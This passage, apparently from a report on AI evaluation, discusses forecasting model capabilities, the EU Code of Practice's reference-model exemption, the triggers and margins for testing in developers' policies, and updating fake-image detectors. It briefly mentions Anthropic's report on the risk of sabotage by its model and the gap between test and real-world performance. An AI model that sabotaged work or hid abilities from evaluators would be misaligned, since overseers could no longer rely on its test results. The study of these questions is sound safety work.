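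*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the problem to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. The study covered five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, the calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which is closely related to loss. The next steps convert this to an ordinary probability and divide it by the total probability of all the answers on offer. The model's choice is the answer with the largest share, and accuracy records only whether that choice is correct.

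Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result for a single question followed the computing power used in training, at each step of calculating the score. On ARC Challenge, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first step. That share fell to about 40% once the calculation compared the correct answer with the other options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

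An invented example shows why. A small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.01, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The correct answer is now twice as probable, so the loss on it has improved, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer. To forecast accuracy, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of particular wrong answers. Scoring the probabilities instead of the final choice helped little, because the wrong answers still affected the result.

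This explanation applies to multiple-choice questions, and the largest model in the study had only 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A hacking task has no short list of wrong answers, so forecasts of performance on it may fail for other reasons. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite work that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks, since fluctuations on single questions partly cancel. But the developer of a possibly dangerous model wants to forecast one ability, not the average. Another study they cite found that abilities become predictable only after loss has fallen below a certain level. If so, a developer whose small models all have losses above that level has no trend to extrapolate from.

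Ruan and colleagues' observational approach doesn't require training a new series of models for each forecast. They found that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into general ability, and that several abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be found by testing small models. A developer can estimate a new family's efficiency by training small members of it first. Outsiders usually can't, and they may not know how large the finished model is. Only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table had a published parameter count. BenchPress avoids this difficulty because it doesn't use computing power as an input, but it can't make a forecast until someone has tested the model.

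### Reading how a model solved the easy tasks

Even when a suite is saturated, models may differ in how they solve its tasks. One model might find a bug immediately, while another tries ten wrong ideas first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tests whether such differences can predict success on harder tasks.

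The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They used models from one half-year as references and models from the next as targets. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to saturated tasks, so the methods could not use a model's mistakes. They then measured each target's real ability on the remaining, harder tasks, using item response theory.

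The most successful method, pairwise judging, uses a language model to compare two transcripts (full records of how models solved their tasks) and judge the models' relative ability. It then converts these judgements into a prediction using the reference models, whose ability is known. The baseline gave every target the average ability of the reference models, because saturated scores don't distinguish between the targets.

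Over 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26 for pairwise judging and 5.3 times as large, 1.37, for the baseline. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability, so pairwise judging's predictions were a little more than twice as close. If a unit means the same as it did in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks, an error of 0.5 is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of passing a task.

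The baseline is also easy to beat. New models are usually better than those of the previous half-year, so assigning them the old average score tends to underrate them. A baseline that added the usual half-yearly improvement would have been a harder test.

The advantage over the baseline was clearest in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The error was also lower in science and mathematics, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Other methods, including scoring each transcript on its own and measuring simple features such as length, did worse overall.

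Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning. Hiding it roughly tripled or quadrupled the prediction error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because companies often withhold the reasoning of their best models. Still, with all reasoning hidden, the coding predictions beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

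Pairwise judging was also no less accurate for targets further above the best reference model, while the errors of the other methods grew. The regressions of Zhang and colleagues failed on this kind of extrapolation. A judge may still be able to tell which of two solutions is better when both are better than any it has seen, whereas a regression has to extend a formula beyond its data. That explanation is only a guess, and the study covers one half-year ahead at a time.

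### When the next model is of a new kind

Predictions seem to suffer less when a new model comes from an unfamiliar family or developer than when it is stronger than the models already tested. Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, from the data and then predicted its members' scores. The best regression's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other model by the developer of the model they were predicting, and the effect on their predictions did not meet their standard for significance. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which probably makes a new model's scores easier to predict.

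In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) evaluated a method that relies more directly on similarity between models. It converts each answer to a list of numbers, places models with similar answers close together on a map, and predicts a new model's score from its position. To test it, they left out one model family at a time. With four questions from MedQA, a medical exam, the method's predictions were off by 9.7 points, compared with 17.7 for the plain average of those questions. With 64 questions from a mathematics benchmark, the plain average was more accurate, off by 3.9 points compared with 7.0 for the method.

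Helm and colleagues also proved that, with enough older models, a simple version of their method will beat the plain average. The proof assumes that all models are drawn independently from one distribution, and that for any possible new model there is some chance of drawing an older one close to it. A model built on a new principle violates the second assumption if nobody has built anything similar.

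Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were such a change. The transcript study repeated its predictions for earlier periods, using references from late 2024 to judge the mathematical ability of eight models from early 2025. The squared error was 0.24 for the three models without this training but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the method rated each of them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On Nguyen and Fithian's scale, underrating a model by 2.5 units means expecting it to solve half of a set of problems when it would solve about 92% of them.

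The longer transcripts don't fully explain the failure. Hiding the reasoning text cut the error to 3.37, though with only five models the improvement could be chance. The reasoning models were also much stronger at mathematics than their predecessors, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a new kind of model from that of a large jump in ability. But pairwise judging worked well on stronger models in the later periods, when the references also included reasoning models. This suggests that the new training changed what a good solution looks like, so the old relation between solutions and ability no longer held.

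Pairwise judging also failed to beat the baseline in less unusual periods. In mathematics and science together, it failed in four of ten half-year tests, only one of them in early 2025. Its good results for late 2025 and early 2026 therefore don't guarantee a good result for the next half-year, even without another change of this size.

The forward test by Zeng and Papailiopoulos offers no evidence about such a break, because the period it covers begins after the release of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. They chose the 27 models before looking at any errors, to leave enough older models to learn from. A few scores from a new model would still give BenchPress some information about a jump in ability, whereas a forecast from past trends alone would include none. On Epoch AI's index, extending the slower trend of non-reasoning models would have given a forecast about 8 points too low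 after a year, nearly twice the difference between o1 and o3.

These errors are dangerous in a safety test because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a model without the precautions it needs, while one that is too high leads to unnecessary precautions. Methods that learn from weaker models are prone to forecasting too low because they pull predictions towards what those models could do. Testing the new model on a small random sample of hard tasks avoids this bias, since its average score doesn't depend on older models. With 50 tasks, the average would be off by about five points for any kind of model, but somebody has to build tasks that the new model can still fail.

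## How long may an evaluation result be relied on?

Even a tester with hard enough tasks can't repeat them every week, because a full round of tests takes time. Meanwhile, developers train new models and customers connect existing ones to new tools, so companies and regulators need rules for when they can still rely on an old result.

### When a new model can rely on an older one's tests

Some of the most detailed rules are in a code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. One chapter covers the safety of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's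 enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through a full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
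- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted if the developer built the model. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The new model has three conditions of its own:

- The developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
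- On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small increase in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

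The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, words two of these conditions differently. It requires the benchmarks to measure both general and risk-specific abilities, but it leaves design and access to tools out of the list of differences.

If a model qualifies for the exemption, its developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of that report. The developer still has to assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. The exemption therefore mostly removes outside checks, and the developer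 decides whether it applies.

The rule assumes that two models are about equally dangerous if they have equal scores on short benchmarks and no known relevant differences. This is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of a tested model, but much less reasonable when the benchmark is nearly saturated. A clearly stronger model may then score only about a point higher, as in the earlier example of pass rates of 98% and 99.3%. With 200 independent questions, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so a developer could easily conclude that the two models are equal.

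The reference model may never have had a full assessment either, since any model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference if nothing else suggests its risk is unacceptable. It is also unclear whether a model that skipped outside testing can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases could add up. If five successive models each scored two points above the last, the fifth would be ten points above the only model that outsiders had tested.

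Many of the score predictions failed because they extended results from weaker models to stronger ones. The rule avoids this mistake, since a successor that scores clearly higher usually doesn't qualify and its developer needs new evidence.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped. Until then, its model can stay exempt based on a comparison that no longer holds. The developer must still update its risk report during that time if it has reason to think its case for safety is materially weaker.

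### What triggers a new test

The Code requires a risk assessment of every covered model before its release. The developer must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for safety no longer holds. Such grounds include the model gaining access to new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the tests don't reflect real use. If the grounds arise from a change the developer makes, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

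The Code also requires a developer to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a fixed time or a given amount of training.

Companies' own policies once had more specific triggers for testing. In the first version of its framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever "effective compute" had grown sixfold. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so tripling both multiplies it by nine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the trigger at a fourfold increase. Both companies added a time limit because fine-tuning and better tools can also improve a model, and Anthropic had no good way to measure how much.

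Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) relies more on judgement. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

| Rules | Change that triggers new work | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times the effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
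| Anthropic, 2025 | 4 times the effective compute | 6 months of fine-tuning and other improvements |
| EU Code, 2025 | Any change that materially weakens the case for safety | 6 months, for the most capable models |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | A report every 3 to 6 months |

If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase nearly ten. At that rate, the time limits would usually be reached first.

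Some models are used heavily inside the company but never released to the public. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if such a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of speeding up AI research than any it has analysed before. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model meets this condition, which may be some time after the model was first used.

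According to Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026), the company completed a round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush when testing what a model could do at its best. Each result may be more accurate, but the company must rely on it for twice as long.

Fixed compute thresholds can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that this threshold covered a handful of models when the law passed but could cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years.

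### How large the margin has to be

A developer that tests every six months needs a margin for whatever might happen in between. If a capability grows at a steady rate, the calculation is simple:

growth between tests = 2^(days between tests ÷ days it takes to double)

If the capability doubles every 105 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(182.5/105), or about 3.3, in six months. The developer therefore has to act while the upper limit of its estimate is still less than 1/3.3, or about 30%, of the dangerous level. If running the next tests and putting precautions in place each take a month, the margin has to cover eight months rather than six.

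The table applies this to the earlier example of a developer that wants extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

| Time the margin has to cover | Growth | Highest acceptable upper limit today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.3 times | 12 hours |
| 8 months | 5.0 times | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 11 times | 3.6 hours |

The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's suite was 12 hours, which would have left just enough margin for six months but not for eight.

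The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the capability doubles every 75 days instead, it grows 5.4-fold in six months, and the highest acceptable upper limit falls to about seven hours. METR's estimates make such a rate plausible. They rose fivefold, from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. However, the second estimate is very uncertain and comes from a newer version of the suite.

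The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for later improvements, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer can measure that accuracy by comparing each forecast with the next result, which shows how often its margin would have been too small.

Few developers may be able to calculate such a margin with confidence. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 it disclosed that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't make such predictions with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative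 predictions later.

Developers can also introduce precautions early. Google DeepMind (2025) reports applying some safety and security measures before a model reaches the capability level that would require them. If these early measures are strong enough, testing late does less harm.

### Sudden jumps and declared assumptions

A margin based on steady growth gives little protection against a sudden jump, and some dangers have no scale on which a threefold increase would mean anything. For example, under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a model crosses the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon. The policy focuses on weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and its example of "scarce" is a few hundred specialists in the world.

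In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. That doubt concerned what might come later, so it is compatible with Anthropic's judgement about a model the company could test. A model could fail to replace an expert because it lacks one skill, and a new training method could supply that skill all at once.

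Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low, but it doesn't prescribe what evidence they should use. This lets evaluators respond to surprises, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

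Judgements about existing models are also becoming harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold in its policy at the time. But it added that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though the policy required such an analysis only for models above the threshold.

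The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in pre-release tests and in real use. A margin for growth between tests doesn't close this gap, because if a test misses an ability the model already has, the developer adds the margin to the wrong starting number. Testing more often may only repeat the mistake.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to stop if they can't do so. The Code requires some of this. A developer has to report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. It also has to estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk and explain the assumptions behind that estimate.

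The Code lets developers proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but it doesn't require them to stop over every unproven assumption. Barnett and Thiergart's rule is much stricter, since they found in 2024 that developers couldn't properly justify many of the usual assumptions. Applied literally, the rule could have halted most work on the strongest models. Barnett and Thiergart would presumably accept that result, because they don't think developers should treat a weak test as evidence of safety.

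Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is about competition and doesn't make the tests more reliable. It would also be much weaker if every leading developer had to follow the same rule.

Declaring assumptions is useful even without a duty to stop. If a developer writes down that it expects a capability to double no faster than every 105 days, outsiders can check that assumption against each new model, which they can't do with a statement that the margin is "appropriate".

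### Updating detectors instead of predicting generators

The developer of a detector can often update it soon after a new generator appears, so prediction matters less. Once the generator is public, the developer can collect its images and then has to predict only how the detector will do on more images from a known generator. This is the easier of the two tasks that Dunn and colleagues distinguished.

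The easiest update is to change only the threshold. Suppose the developer has 100 images from the new generator, made and processed in the same way as those the detector will be used on, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest detector score. The next image from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or above the threshold. Conformal prediction uses the same reasoning. With 19 images, setting the threshold at the lowest score gives a 95% chance.

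These guarantees are marginal, so the true catch rate after one update could be lower. To check it, the developer needs new images. If the detector catches at least 87 of another 100, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches more than 80% of that generator's fakes.

The new threshold will usually be lower, so the developer also has to check how many recent photographs the detector now flags. Sometimes no threshold works, as when Yang and colleagues tried to adjust a detector for images from VQDM. The developer then has to retrain the detector. Ding and colleagues needed only about 240 fakes per generator, but they retrained on 26 generators at once, so their result doesn't show that 240 images from one generator would be enough. A retrained detector also has to be tested again on the older generators, because its scores for them may have changed.

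How quickly a detector is updated for a new generator matters a great deal. Suppose a detector misses 43% of the generator's fakes, as the best one did in the test by Thakur and colleagues, and retraining lowers this to 5%. Suppose also that people use the generator equally often throughout its first year, and that collecting images, retraining the detector and checking it take a month.

| When the developer starts retraining | Average delay | Fakes missed in the first year |
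|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 43% |
| Every three months | 2.5 months | 13% |
| Every month | 1.5 months | 10% |
| As soon as a major generator appears | 1 month | 8% |

Apart from the 43%, these numbers are invented. They suggest that a developer gains most from having some schedule, and that starting at each major release is better than waiting for a fixed date. But the maker of a closed product may change its generator without telling anyone, so the developer should also test fresh images from the main products at regular intervals.

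Benchmarks need updating too. The newest generator in AI-GenBench dates from August 2024, while AIGI-26 includes 12 from 2026. Adding generators isn't enough if the benchmark reports only an overall average, because good scores on many old generators can hide failures on a few new ones.

The most informative score comes from running an unchanged detector on the new generators before anyone can train on their images. The organisers could collect detectors from developers, test them, and only then publish the images, which would give the benchmark a series of real forward tests.

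Even a series that adds four generators every three months would take nearly four years to reach the 59 needed to bound the failure rate at 5%. By then the oldest results would probably be weak evidence about new generators, and few people would still be using the detector unchanged. Regular updates can keep a detector useful, but its developer may never have enough current evidence for a strong claim about generators that don't exist yet.

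### Two claims with end dates

The example claim at the start was that FOX's mean AUROC on the generators of 2027 would be within 0.03 of 0.934, with 90% confidence. The published results don't support a range that narrow. FOX's failure on FLUX.2 Klein is enough by itself to make the standard deviation of its 14 scores at least 0.11. Even if the next 14 generators came from the same population, FOX's mean score on them could easily differ from the old mean by 0.07.

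A claim about the chance of failure is easier to defend. Suppose FOX fails on a generator if its AUROC is below 0.80. Its mean over the 14 generators, together with its scores on FLUX.2 Klein and GPT-Image-2, implies that it failed on two at most. With two failures among 14 independent generators, the 90% upper bound on the failure rate is about 34%. The claim could then be:

> With 90% confidence, the published version of FOX has at most a 34% chance of scoring an AUROC below 0.80 on a text-to-image generator released to the public between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The claim covers unedited images generated at default settings and compared with photographs like those in FOX's original tests. It assumes that the new generators and the 14 already tested are independent draws from one population. It expires on 30 June 2027, and is void if FOX scores below 0.80 on four or more of the first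 six new generators tested.

If the true failure rate were 34%, four or more failures in six would happen about 11% of the time, so this rule would sometimes void a correct claim, but an early warning is worth that risk. The end date, June 2027, is a judgement. By then, new generators will be about two years newer than GPT-Image-1, one of the generators used to train FOX.

This is a weak claim even if the draws are independent. A newsroom could use FOX to decide which pictures to check first, but not to clear a picture as real. The claim also doesn't cover the share of fakes caught at a fixed threshold.

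For capabilities, METR's suite can support a claim about models that are still well within its range:

> If a model's time horizon has an upper limit of 12 hours on METR's 228-task suite on 31 December 2026, its horizon on similar software tasks will stay below 40 hours until 30 June 2027, even with new tools, better prompts or further fine-tuning. This assumes that such improvements don't double the horizon more often than every 105 days. The claim doesn't cover the model's successors, and it is void if a new test puts the upper limit for any version of the model above 40 hours.

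If METR's fitted curve is right, there is about a 2.5% chance that the model's horizon was already above the upper limit when METR tested it. Nobody has a similar figure for the assumption about growth, so anyone making the claim has to state that assumption. A developer could check it by retesting the model after three months with the best tools then available. If the horizon estimate had more than roughly doubled, the developer would have a reason to withdraw the claim early.

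If the claim had also covered successor models, it would have failed quickly. In January 2026, when the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 12 hours, METR could have made the same claim about Anthropic's next model. Within weeks, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, which would have voided the claim even though nobody had shown that the model could do 40-hour tasks.
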